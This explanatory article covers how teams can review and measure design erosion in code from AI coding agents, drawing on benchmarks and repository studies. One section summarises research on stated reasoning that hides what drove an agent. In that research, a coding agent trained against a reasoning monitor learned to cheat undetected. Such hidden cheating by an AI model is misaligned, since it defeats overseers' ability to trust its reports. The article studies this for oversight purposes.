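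Konrad and colleagues call this an illustration. The prompts were for different features, so different structures are to be expected. The database is more interesting because the prompt, as they summarise it, did not include one. A reviewer could check every line of the database code and still not ask whether the project should have a database. Konrad and colleagues recommend recording such choices as architecture decisions and requiring a design review when a change exceeds a set size.

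Using an AI to review the structure can introduce more design decisions that no one has reviewed. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), agents made 60 successive changes to an application built from small connected functions. Varying the agents' instructions barely affected where the application's complexity ended up. Adding an AI reviewer raised the most complex file's share of that complexity from 8.6% to 13.5%, apparently because the reviewer suggested merging functions. The results don't show whether this improved or harmed the design. A team that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it the intended design, and a person should check any restructuring it proposes.

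### Recording how the agent made the change

Reviewers often want to know more than the diff contains. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that when an AI-written pull request lacks reasons for the change, evidence of testing or a responsible owner, the reviewer has to supply them. Casserini and colleagues propose providing some of this missing information by showing the reviewer how the agent arrived at its change, which they call process-oriented explainability.

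The proposal has three parts. A person first writes the design rules in a form that a program can read. Software around the agent then records each piece of its reasoning, each tool call and the result. Finally, a program turns this record into a graph that links stated reasons to actions, and flags any reason that conflicts with a rule. For the catalogue cache, a simplified record might be:

```
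task    add a caching layer to speed up the product catalogue
open    web/catalogue_controller.ts
reason  query the database directly for lower latency
          -> conflicts with: only data/ queries the database
edit    web/catalogue_controller.ts   (+1 import, +1 query)
run     unit tests: passed
```

| Part | What it adds in the caching case |
|---|---|
| Design rules | A standard to compare the change with. An ordinary import check could find the violation using this part alone. |
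| Record of reasoning and tool calls | Evidence that the agent chose to bypass the layer for speed, available before it edits the file |
| Graph | A direct route from the new query to the stated reason for it, without reading the whole record |

An import check would have found this violation anyway, so the record mainly helps by explaining it. Knowing that speed was the reason could help the team decide what to do. For rules that no import check can enforce, such as the one about storage keys, the record might be the first sign of a problem.

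*Beyond the 'Diff'* contains no experiment and does not measure whether reviewers with the graph find more violations or work faster. Its scenario is invented, including the agent's conveniently explicit reason.

### What the record can miss

An agent's stated reason may not be what drove its action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note suggesting an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. By analogy, a coding agent might write that it queried the database directly "for lower latency" when it was imitating a nearby file.

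An agent's stated reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one language model watch another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested design rules. It makes sense for reviewers to look into any stated intention to break a rule, but not to accept a stated intention to follow one as proof that the agent did.

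An agent that doesn't know a rule has no reason to mention it. If the record for the cache had contained only "load the products into the cache", nothing in it would have conflicted with the rule. The same is true of most accidental duplicates. The agent that wrote a second date parser would have recorded that it needed to read a date, with no mention of the existing parser.

Tool calls are better evidence in such cases because the surrounding software records them, whatever the agent writes about its reasons. If the agent never searched for existing date functions, the record will show that, but a recorded search doesn't prove that the agent used what it found. In the RepoReuse experiments, agents opened almost all of their own earlier functions and still rewrote some of them.

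Records also take time to read, and automatic flags only partly solve this because false alarms add up over a long session, as they do when a judge checks many rules. If the program wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, about 87% of 200-step sessions without a violation will have at least one false alarm. Reviewers who are short of time would soon learn to ignore the flags.

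### Whether reviewers still know the system

Every method of review so far depends on someone who knows the system. Casserini and colleagues warn that as agents do more of the work, developers lose their understanding of the whole system, miss more violations and then find the system even harder to understand. They call this "cognitive debt", a term they take from a study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, but that study is weak support for a claim about experienced programmers.

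Some evidence suggests that reviewers may be learning less from code review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of respondents agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. The lower share of "why" questions about agents' code would also be consistent with this, since reviewers learn partly by asking them. Neither result measures how well anyone knows a particular codebase.

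Casserini and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers can reconstruct the main steps the agent took and recognise any that were not allowed. The first half of that test is too easy, because a reviewer could recount every step of the cache change without knowing that the data-access layer hides withdrawn products. It would be more informative to ask reviewers, before they open the diff, which existing parts of the system the change should use.

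### An order for the review

A reviewer with limited time can start with the facts that are quickest to check and most likely to reveal a design problem. This order is a recommendation based on the evidence above, and it has no experiment behind it. Suppose an agent has added emails that tell customers when a product is back in stock. Two commands list most of the new imports and all of the new files:

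```
git diff main...HEAD | grep '^+.*import '
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=A main...HEAD
```

The reviewer looks first at the new dependencies, which here include a library for sending email, imported in `stock/`. The layering rules may not forbid it, but the reviewer should ask why the stock component needs to send email. The project's package file is also worth checking, because a library can be listed there even if the command finds no import of it.

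The reviewer next looks at the new components. The second command prints `stock/restock_mailer.ts`. The reviewer can guess from the name what this component does and ask whether the shop already has one that does the same, since an online shop almost certainly sends other emails.

A reviewer can use the record of an agent's searches to find existing code that the agent missed. Suppose an agent adds a feature that emails customers when a product is back in stock, and it searched for "restock" and "backInStock" but never for "email" or "notification". The reviewer runs the missing search and finds `notifications/send.ts`, which skips customers who have unsubscribed. The new feature bypasses that file and would email them anyway, but its tests pass because none of them includes such a customer. If the agent had opened `notifications/send.ts` and decided against using it, the reviewer would check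 its stated reason against the code. Without a record, the reviewer has to do all of the searching, but the search takes only a minute.

In this case the reviewer can send the change back before reading the new code closely, since the agent will have to replace much of it. Otherwise the reviewer reads the code last and can concentrate on problems that the earlier steps don't reveal, such as a missing permission check, the use of another component's storage key, or a database query sent through a general-purpose function.

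## Measuring how structure changes over a long agent run

An agent working on a large task may make dozens of changes before anyone reviews the result. A test at the end of the run can confirm that the program does everything requested so far, but it reveals very little about the early design choices, because the problems they cause appear only when someone asks for the next feature. By then, a lot of code depends on those choices.

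Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, give the example of a command-line tool that searches source code. The first version has to handle only Python files, and an agent could write it in either of these ways:

```
# the same check, repeated wherever the program needs it
if path.endswith(".py"): ...

# one list that the whole program uses
LANGUAGES = {".py": search_python}
```

Both designs pass every test for the first version. The second request adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. Each time, the first design needs edits throughout the program, while the second design mostly needs new entries in the list.

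### A benchmark in which agents extend their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, a new session receives the code from the previous one and a description of the next feature, but not the earlier conversation. The description covers only what the program must do at its command line or web interface, so the agent chooses the internal structure and must build later features on it. The agent never sees the tests.

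Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and report three solve rates. GPT-5.5 had the highest isolated and strict rates:

| Solve rate | What the code must pass | GPT-5.5, of 196 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Tests of behaviour that the description states or shows | 131 (66.8%) |
| Isolated | All the new tests for this checkpoint | 55 (28.1%) |
| Strict | All the new tests and every test from earlier checkpoints | 29 (14.8%) |

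At 26 checkpoints, GPT-5.5's new feature worked but something from an earlier checkpoint did not. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict rate is harsh because a single unrepaired fault makes every later checkpoint fail too. The hidden tests also include unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the description.

The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Poor early choices could explain both trends, but so could harder features and a larger program.

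### The erosion and verbosity scores

The benchmark also scores the code itself at each checkpoint. Its "structural erosion" score measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. This is much narrower than architecture erosion, which is the gap between the intended design and the code.

The score uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop normally adds 1. Every function f then gets a mass:

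mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. An agent then adds a feature by extending the large function to a complexity of 18 and 144 lines:

| | Large function | Ten small functions | Erosion |
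|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 × √100 = 120 | 10 × 4 × √25 = 200 | 120 / 320 = 37.5% |
| After | 18 × √144 = 216 | 200 | 216 / 416 = 52% |

The threshold at 10 makes the score jump. If the large function had started with a complexity of 10, erosion would have been zero, and a single extra `if` would have raised erosion to 110 / 310, or 35%. The score can also fall when nothing has improved. Adding ten more small functions to the original program lowers it from 37.5% to 23% without changing the large function. An agent could bring it down to zero by cutting the large function in half at an arbitrary point. The complexity of the largest functions is therefore worth recording alongside the score.

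The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a clone / all lines of code

A line that both matches a pattern and belongs to a clone counts once. If 200 lines of a 1,000-line program match a pattern, 100 belong to clones and 40 are in both groups, verbosity is 260 / 1,000, or 26%. Many of the patterns are trivial. One listed on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`.

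Neither score measures which modules depend on which. The direct database query in the catalogue's controller adds an import and a call but no branch, so it would hardly change erosion. The query is not wasteful or duplicated, so it would not raise verbosity either. Nor would the scores detect a cycle between two packages or the use of another component's storage key. SlopCodeBench has no layering rules for agents to break, so its results measure how tidily agents organise their own code, not whether they respect somebody else's design.

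### How the code changed from one checkpoint to the next

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is inevitable as a program grows, but the average complexity of the most complex function in each program also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing computing resources over eight checkpoints. Its `main()` function grew at every checkpoint, from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. The last version used a handwritten loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, and the agent never moved the repeated code into a helper function.

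Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from the history of each:

| | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

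In the last two rows, agents' code gets worse five to seven times as fast per step as the repositories' code, but the steps are not comparable. An agent's step is one whole feature, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain one small fix or hundreds of changes.

The difference in average scores is harder to dismiss, since only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. But the repositories include scientific libraries and web frameworks, while the agents wrote small tools and servers from scratch. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions. Most of the repositories also became more verbose over time (fourth row), so such drift is common in ordinary projects too.

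### What better prompts changed

The main runs used a prompt that asked only for a working solution. In a further experiment, three models received an "anti-slop" prompt, which told them to avoid overgrown functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary checks and variables used only once. These are the averages over each run:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Verbosity, plain prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop | Strict rate, plain prompt | Strict rate, anti-slop |
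|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract says that such guidance reduces initial erosion and verbosity "by up to a third". That is about right for verbosity but understates the effect on erosion. The body of the paper reports that erosion fell by up to 62.3% at the start of a problem. The averages in the table are consistent with this larger effect, since GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half.

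Quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the prompts, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompts improve the starting point but do little to slow the decline. The prompts are still useful to a team, because code that starts out tidier and declines at the same rate stays tidier.

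The prompt named several of the patterns that the scores count, so part of the improvement may come from agents avoiding those patterns without designing the code any better. The anti-slop prompt may also have led agents to solve fewer checkpoints. GPT-5.5 strictly solved 18 with it and 29 without it. An agent told to avoid extra defensive checks might leave out some that the hidden tests require, but one run per prompt is too few to establish this. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, reduced erosion less and lowered the strict rate by 3.6 points on average.

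### Results for newer models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes models released since the paper, but not yet GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
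| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 28.1% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
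| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The best strict rate has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5, from 29 to 32. GPT-6 Astra's code is much less verbose than GPT-5.5's but more eroded, so less verbose code isn't necessarily less eroded.

All three models listed at two effort settings had lower erosion at the higher setting. For Opus 5.5 the drop was large, from 0.70 to 0.50, but the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17 and the solve rates did not improve. A team that compared the two settings by tests alone would choose the cheaper one and get the more eroded code. The leaderboard gives only averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

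### Whether stronger models write more tangled code

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) argue that more capable models write code that is more bloated and more tightly coupled, meaning its parts depend more on each other. They base this on two experiments with models from 2024 and 2025.

In the first, five models solved 90 programming-contest problems. A checking tool found 11 overlong functions in the solutions by the largest Qwen model (480 billion parameters), 7 in those by a smaller Qwen model (30 billion) and 1 in the human solutions. But Llama 3.3 (70 billion) had none, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models often fail before they have written enough code to exceed the limit.

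A more detailed prompt did not reduce the number of long functions. The prompt told the models to put the core logic inside a single method, which makes this result less surprising.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary development. MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer, used the largest Qwen model to write four versions of each of five applications, working from increasingly demanding descriptions. The number of architectural smells in these 20 programs increased with the lines of code, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean that the programs rank in the same order on both measures). Zhu and colleagues call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law".

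A program with twice as much code has more places for a smell to occur, so the raw count would correlate strongly with code size even if quality stayed the same. Smells per thousand lines would be a better test. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show that stronger models produce more coupling. The later prompts added features, such as coins and a menu in a game, but no further guidance on design, so they are a weak test of the paper's conclusion that more detailed prompts don't help.

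Zhu and colleagues' more useful finding is what they call a "modular mirage". The agents split their code into separate files, as instructed, but scattered related behaviour across them and made modules depend on others that were likely to change. A check that only confirms the right folders exist would accept such a program.

### Whether poor structure makes the next change fail

SlopCodeBench gives little evidence that agents find eroded code harder to extend. A checkpoint's erosion score had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Lines of code correlated more strongly with that pass rate (−0.212) and were also the best predictor of the next checkpoint's cost (0.502, compared with 0.167 for erosion). Differences in difficulty between problems could hide a real effect, but these results give no basis for stopping a run because its erosion score has passed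 a threshold.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested the effect of earlier code more directly. They took real projects from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them. The rewritten code had to pass the project's existing tests. An agent then worked on the same follow-up issue twice, once starting from the agent-written version and once from the original human version.

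Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 went from resolving 45.2% of issues to 32.0%. The average drop was 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and each attempted every issue only once per version of the code.

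Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors partly explained the results, but differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions did not. For instance, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. When only one version led to success, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

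At least some of the damage that agents pass on is therefore altered behaviour that existing tests didn't cover. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a second study, SWE-Maintain, with a similar result. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points in that study already failed earlier tests, and those that passed showed no clear disadvantage.

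These experiments test only one or a few further changes, and a bad structure might take longer to do harm. Other benchmarks follow longer sequences but score them only by tests. Orlanski and colleagues cite EvoClaw, which carries agents' code forward through 98 milestones and reports pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. Snorkel AI lists LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. The top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 48.9%. Having another agent build on the code is a promising way to measure design because it doesn't depend on choosing the right complexity formula.

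### What to measure at each checkpoint

A team can set checkpoints in its own long runs, one after each feature or, if the task has no natural divisions, after a fixed number of commits. Tagging each one, for example with `git tag checkpoint-3`, lets the team return to it later. The checks below start with those that have the strongest evidence or enforce an explicit rule. No study has tested them as a set.

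| Check | What it can reveal | What to do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Run every test from earlier checkpoints | Features that the latest change broke | Repair it before adding anything else |
| Send the same missing, empty and invalid inputs to this version and the previous one | Altered validation or error handling | Undo the change unless the feature needed it |
| Run the dependency check on the whole project | Forbidden links and files outside the map | Repair the link or approve an exception |
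| Compare new functions with existing ones | Code that the agent rebuilt | Merge the copies that must change together |
| Record total lines and the complexity of the five most complex functions | Logic piling up in one place | Watch the trend |
| Count the existing files that the feature changed | Related behaviour scattered across the program | Watch the trend |

The team should use the same measurement tools, versions and settings throughout a run. An earlier version of Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed GPT-5.5's run with a verbosity of 0.269, and the current one lists the same run at 0.319, probably because the list of patterns counted as wasteful has changed. A team that updated its tools halfway through a run could mistake a change like this for a decline in code quality.

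Agents should see failed tests and forbidden imports, since they can act on a precise error. The complexity figures are better kept for the person overseeing the run, because an agent told to keep every function's complexity below 10 could easily do so by splitting functions in arbitrary places.

The first checkpoint deserves the most careful human review because everything later builds on it and there is still little code to change. The reviewer can test the design at that point by having a fresh agent session add a small feature of the kind the team expects to need, such as a second language in the search tool, on a temporary branch. The reviewer looks at how many existing files the agent had to change and whether the old tests still pass, then deletes the branch. A single test like this is only weak evidence, but it takes little effort and can reveal a hard-coded assumption before four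 more features depend on it.

### When to stop and restructure

A broken earlier feature or an unapproved forbidden dependency should stop the run immediately, because the agent may build on it or copy it. Growth is a matter of judgement. Suppose an agent is writing the catalogue's import of suppliers' product files, one supplier at a time, and the tests pass at every checkpoint:

| After adding | Complexity of `importFile()` | Lines in `importFile()` | Existing files changed |
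|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Supplier B | 9 | 62 | 1 |
| Supplier C | 13 | 90 | 3 |

Each supplier adds branches to the same function and changes more of the existing code than the last, which is a stronger reason to act than the complexity passing 10. If the team plans to add five more suppliers, it should first give each supplier its own module, with one shared list of suppliers. If C is the last supplier, the team could reasonably leave the function alone, since restructuring takes work and may break something.

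Restructuring should be a separate step with no new features, so that any difference in behaviour is a mistake. The team can run the earlier tests and the comparison of invalid inputs before and after restructuring. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, agents' performance dropped most on refactoring when they worked on agent-written code. If the restructured version fails these checks and the agent can't quickly repair it, the team can return to the saved checkpoint and try again.

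## Telling whether a shared repository is eroding

In most projects, people and agents commit to the same codebase, so a new dependency cycle between packages could come from either. The structure may also have been getting worse before anyone used an agent. To tell whether agents are damaging the design, an overseer has to estimate how the design would have changed without them, by comparing the project with similar ones or with its own past.

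Researchers have made such comparisons across hundreds of open-source repositories, and the results seem to conflict. After projects adopt AI coding tools, code complexity rises sharply, but the number of architectural smells barely changes.

### Four architectural smells

Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022), in *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells*, describe four common smells. They detected them with Arcan, a tool that builds a graph of the dependencies between files and packages (groups of files) and searches it for these patterns:

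| Smell | What it means | Example in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Packages depend on each other in a loop | `orders/` imports `billing/`, which imports `orders/` |
| Unstable dependency | A package relies on others that are more likely to change than it is | `data/` imports `promotions/` |
| Hub-like dependency | A package has many dependencies in both directions | 20 packages use `shared/`, which itself uses 18 |
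| God component | A package is far larger than the others | `catalogue/` has 40,000 lines and most packages have 2,000 |

The second smell uses a measure of how exposed a package is to changes elsewhere:

instability = outgoing dependencies / (incoming + outgoing dependencies)

Suppose nine packages depend on `data/`, which depends only on `database/`. The instability of `data/` is then 1/10, or 0.1. If `promotions/` depends on eight packages and two depend on it, its instability is 0.8. A change to any of those eight could force a change to `promotions/`. Once `data/` imports `promotions/`, that change could spread to `data/` and the nine packages that depend on it. Arcan reports the smell when about 30% of a package's dependencies are less stable than the package itself.

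### What smell counts miss

Arcan needs only the code, so researchers can count smells in projects whose intended design nobody has written down. But because Arcan doesn't compare the code with the intended design, the counts only approximate erosion. For example, the cache's direct query adds a dependency from `web/` to `database/`, which breaks the layering rule but creates no cycle, so Arcan would probably report nothing.

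Herold (2020), in *An Initial Study on the Association between Architectural Smells and Degradation*, compared architectural smells with rule violations in one system whose intended architecture was known. Cycles and unstable dependencies were only weakly associated with violations, and hubs were not associated with them.

Counts can also stay flat while the smells get worse. A cycle that grows from three packages to nine still counts as one cycle. In nine industrial projects with over 30 releases each, Sas and colleagues found that smells tended to spread to more files and packages over time. Arcan judges hubs and god components relative to the rest of the system, so adding many small packages can change the count even if the large ones stay the same.

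### Smells in Java projects that adopted agents

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 151 open-source Java repositories. Of these, 74 had signs of a coding agent, such as a CLAUDE.md file or a commit naming an agent as co-author. The other 77 were controls, chosen to resemble the adopters in size, popularity and activity. The study ran Arcan on monthly snapshots of each repository, from six months before adoption to six months after, and obtained 1,811 usable results.

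The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if smells rise by 5% in the adopting repositories and by 4% in the controls over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption is about 1%. Because the projects adopted agents at different times, the researchers modelled the months without adoption, used the model to predict what each adopter's code would have looked like without agents, and compared the prediction with the real code.

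The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had adopted agents. No one can test that directly, but the groups' trends in smell density did not differ noticeably before adoption (p = 0.90), which makes the assumption more plausible.

| Measure | Estimated effect of adoption | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of smells | +1.1% | −8.1% to +11.2% | 0.82 |
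| Lines of code | +12.8% | +4.2% to +22.0% | 0.003 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | −11.0% to −2.3% | 0.004 |

The first row shows no sign that agents added smells, although the data are also compatible with an 11% rise. The total is mostly cycles, which averaged 333 per snapshot, compared with fewer than ten for each other smell. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this was not statistically significant after correction for testing four kinds of smell (p = 0.128).

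### How growth alone lowers density

The last row of the table could easily become a headline about agents improving architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against that reading because the adopters' code grew while their smell counts stayed about the same. The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells | 300 | 303 | +1% |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 112,800 | +12.8% |
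| Smells per thousand lines | 3.00 | 2.69 | −10% |

Nobody has removed any smells, and there are three new ones. Breaking a cycle in the old code takes as much work as before.

This example also gives a fall of about 10%, whereas the study reports 6.7%. Dividing the two published changes gives the same answer as the example:

1.011 / 1.128 = 0.896, a fall of 10.4%

The discrepancy arises because the researchers added one to every value before taking logarithms, since zero has no logarithm. The published 6.7% is therefore the percentage fall in (density + 1), which is smaller than the fall in density itself. For example, if density falls 10% from the median of 3.0 to 2.7, (density + 1) falls only 7.5%, from 4.0 to 3.7.

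Density fell by 13.0% when the researchers used only snapshots that contained smells and did not add one to the counts. The 10.4% figure differs because it comes from the published changes in smells and lines, which were calculated from all the snapshots with one added to the counts. The size of the fall depends on these choices, but its main cause is the same each time.

The rate of bugs, security flaws or any other problem per thousand lines of code can mislead in this way. If agents make the codebase grow faster, the rate can fall while the number of problems rises.

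### Complexity and warnings after adoption

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and 1,380 similar repositories that had not. It measured the code with SonarQube, a program that reports possible bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code. After adoption, SonarQube's warnings rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 41%.

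Both figures are totals for the whole codebase, so some of the increase could come from codebase growth. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase size and the previous month's values, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. He et al. attribute much of the rise in warnings to projects producing more code. The two analyses are hard to fully reconcile because the first also lists lines of code among its controls.

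Larsen and Moghaddam interpret the Cursor results differently. They compare the 30% rise in warnings with a 28.6% rise in "LOC growth" (lines of code) and conclude that each line became slightly worse. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month. Suppose a project with 100,000 lines normally adds 2,000 a month. With 28.6% more, it adds 2,572 a month, and after six months it has about 115,400 lines instead of 112,000. That is only 3% more code, so the two percentages can't be compared.

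*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, with little change in duplication. In 401 of the repositories, agents were the first visible AI tool. The other 117 had already used an AI editor. Two months before the first agent pull request, complexity in those 117 was significantly higher than predicted, so something other than the agent must explain at least that early rise.

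*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same projects, suggests that the averages combine very different results. Among repositories where agents came first, complexity rose by 53% in those with no AI configuration files and by 27% in those with at least one, such as a file of coding rules. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively.

Teams that write rules files may also review code more carefully, and some may have added the files after complexity had already risen. The gap could also be chance. If the two complexity estimates are treated as independent, a difference this large would appear about 18% of the time with no real difference between the groups. These results don't show that a rules file prevents erosion, but adding one takes so little effort that it is worth trying.

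### Whether agent-assisted commits break more rules

Smells and complexity are both indirect measures of whether code follows a design. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* has a more direct one, because it checks commits against import rules that the projects wrote themselves. Ghimire and Damian compared commits that showed signs of an agent with all the others, leaving out those by automatic maintenance bots:

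| | Agent-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to code covered by a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits that broke a rule | 5 | 9 |
| Share | 0.29% | 0.16% |

The share for agent-assisted commits is about 1.8 times the share for the rest. However, the projects that use agents most may also have stricter rules, so Ghimire and Damian made the comparison inside each project and then combined the results. This gave an odds ratio of 2.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the odds of breaking a rule could be slightly lower for agent-assisted commits or about ten times as high.

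Ghimire and Damian call the result "an early signal". Only 14 commits broke a rule, and only eight of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit had any violations. The odds ratio ranged from 1.9 to 5.4 when they left out one project at a time. They estimate that reliably detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 commits, seven times as many as they had.

Agents also repaired fewer violations. Two of the 29 commits that removed a forbidden import were agent-assisted, but about seven would have been if both groups repaired violations at the same rate.

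Even if agent-assisted commits clearly broke more rules than others, their size might explain the difference. Robbes and colleagues found that agent-assisted commits are larger, and a larger commit has more opportunities to break a rule. Comparing violations per line would help show whether agents are more careless or just change more code. Either way, the number of violations that reach the codebase matters to the overseer.

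### How the results can all be right

Complexity and smells describe different levels of structure. An agent that adds ten branches to `importFile()` makes the function harder to follow without adding a dependency between packages. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they haven't tested this.

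Earlier research is mixed on whether problems in the code accompany architectural ones. In one study, 33.8% of SonarQube-style warnings never appeared alongside an architectural smell, while about two-thirds sometimes did. *On the correlation between Architectural Smells and Static Analysis Warnings* (2024) describes one study that found almost no correlation between architectural smells and problems inside the code, and another that linked more than 80% of architectural problems to such code problems.

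How much erosion a study finds may also depend on how long it runs and how old the projects are. Larsen and Moghaddam followed projects for only six months after adoption, and the gap in smell density was still widening at the end. A bad dependency can take longer than that to lead to others. Their projects were also about six years old on average, so most of the structure predated the agents. In SlopCodeBench, where agents built programs from scratch, complexity became concentrated in a few functions within a handful of steps. A new project might therefore show damage sooner than an established one.

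The Java study also lost 24 repositories because Arcan failed on every snapshot of them. Most were among the largest projects, where damage might be greatest. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing projects, density fell by only 2.3%, a change no longer clearly different from zero.

Finally, all these studies rely on visible signs of AI use. *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text and Cursor users can turn theirs off. If some control projects use agents undetected, any effect will tend to look smaller. Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI in 8.9% of their controls. Correcting for that share changes the estimated fall in density only from 6.7% to 7.4%, but the true share may be higher.

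None of this rules out harm from agents in a particular project. The public evidence for a rise in complexity is fairly strong, but the evidence on broken dependency rules is too limited to draw a conclusion. An overseer has to measure their own repository.

### Measuring one repository

A team first needs to record which changes involved an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists traces that can help label old commits, including configuration files, co-author lines, pull-request labels and branch names such as `devin/`. For new commits, the team can leave agent attribution switched on and add a required field for agent use to its pull-request form. The field should also catch code that a developer copied from an agent.

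The team then needs snapshots from before and after it began using agents. This command finds the last commit on the main branch before 1 July:

```
git rev-list -1 --first-parent --before=2026-07-01 main
```

Running it for the first day of each month gives a series like the one in the Java study. Six months of history before adoption is a reasonable minimum, because with less, it is hard to see whether the structure was already changing.

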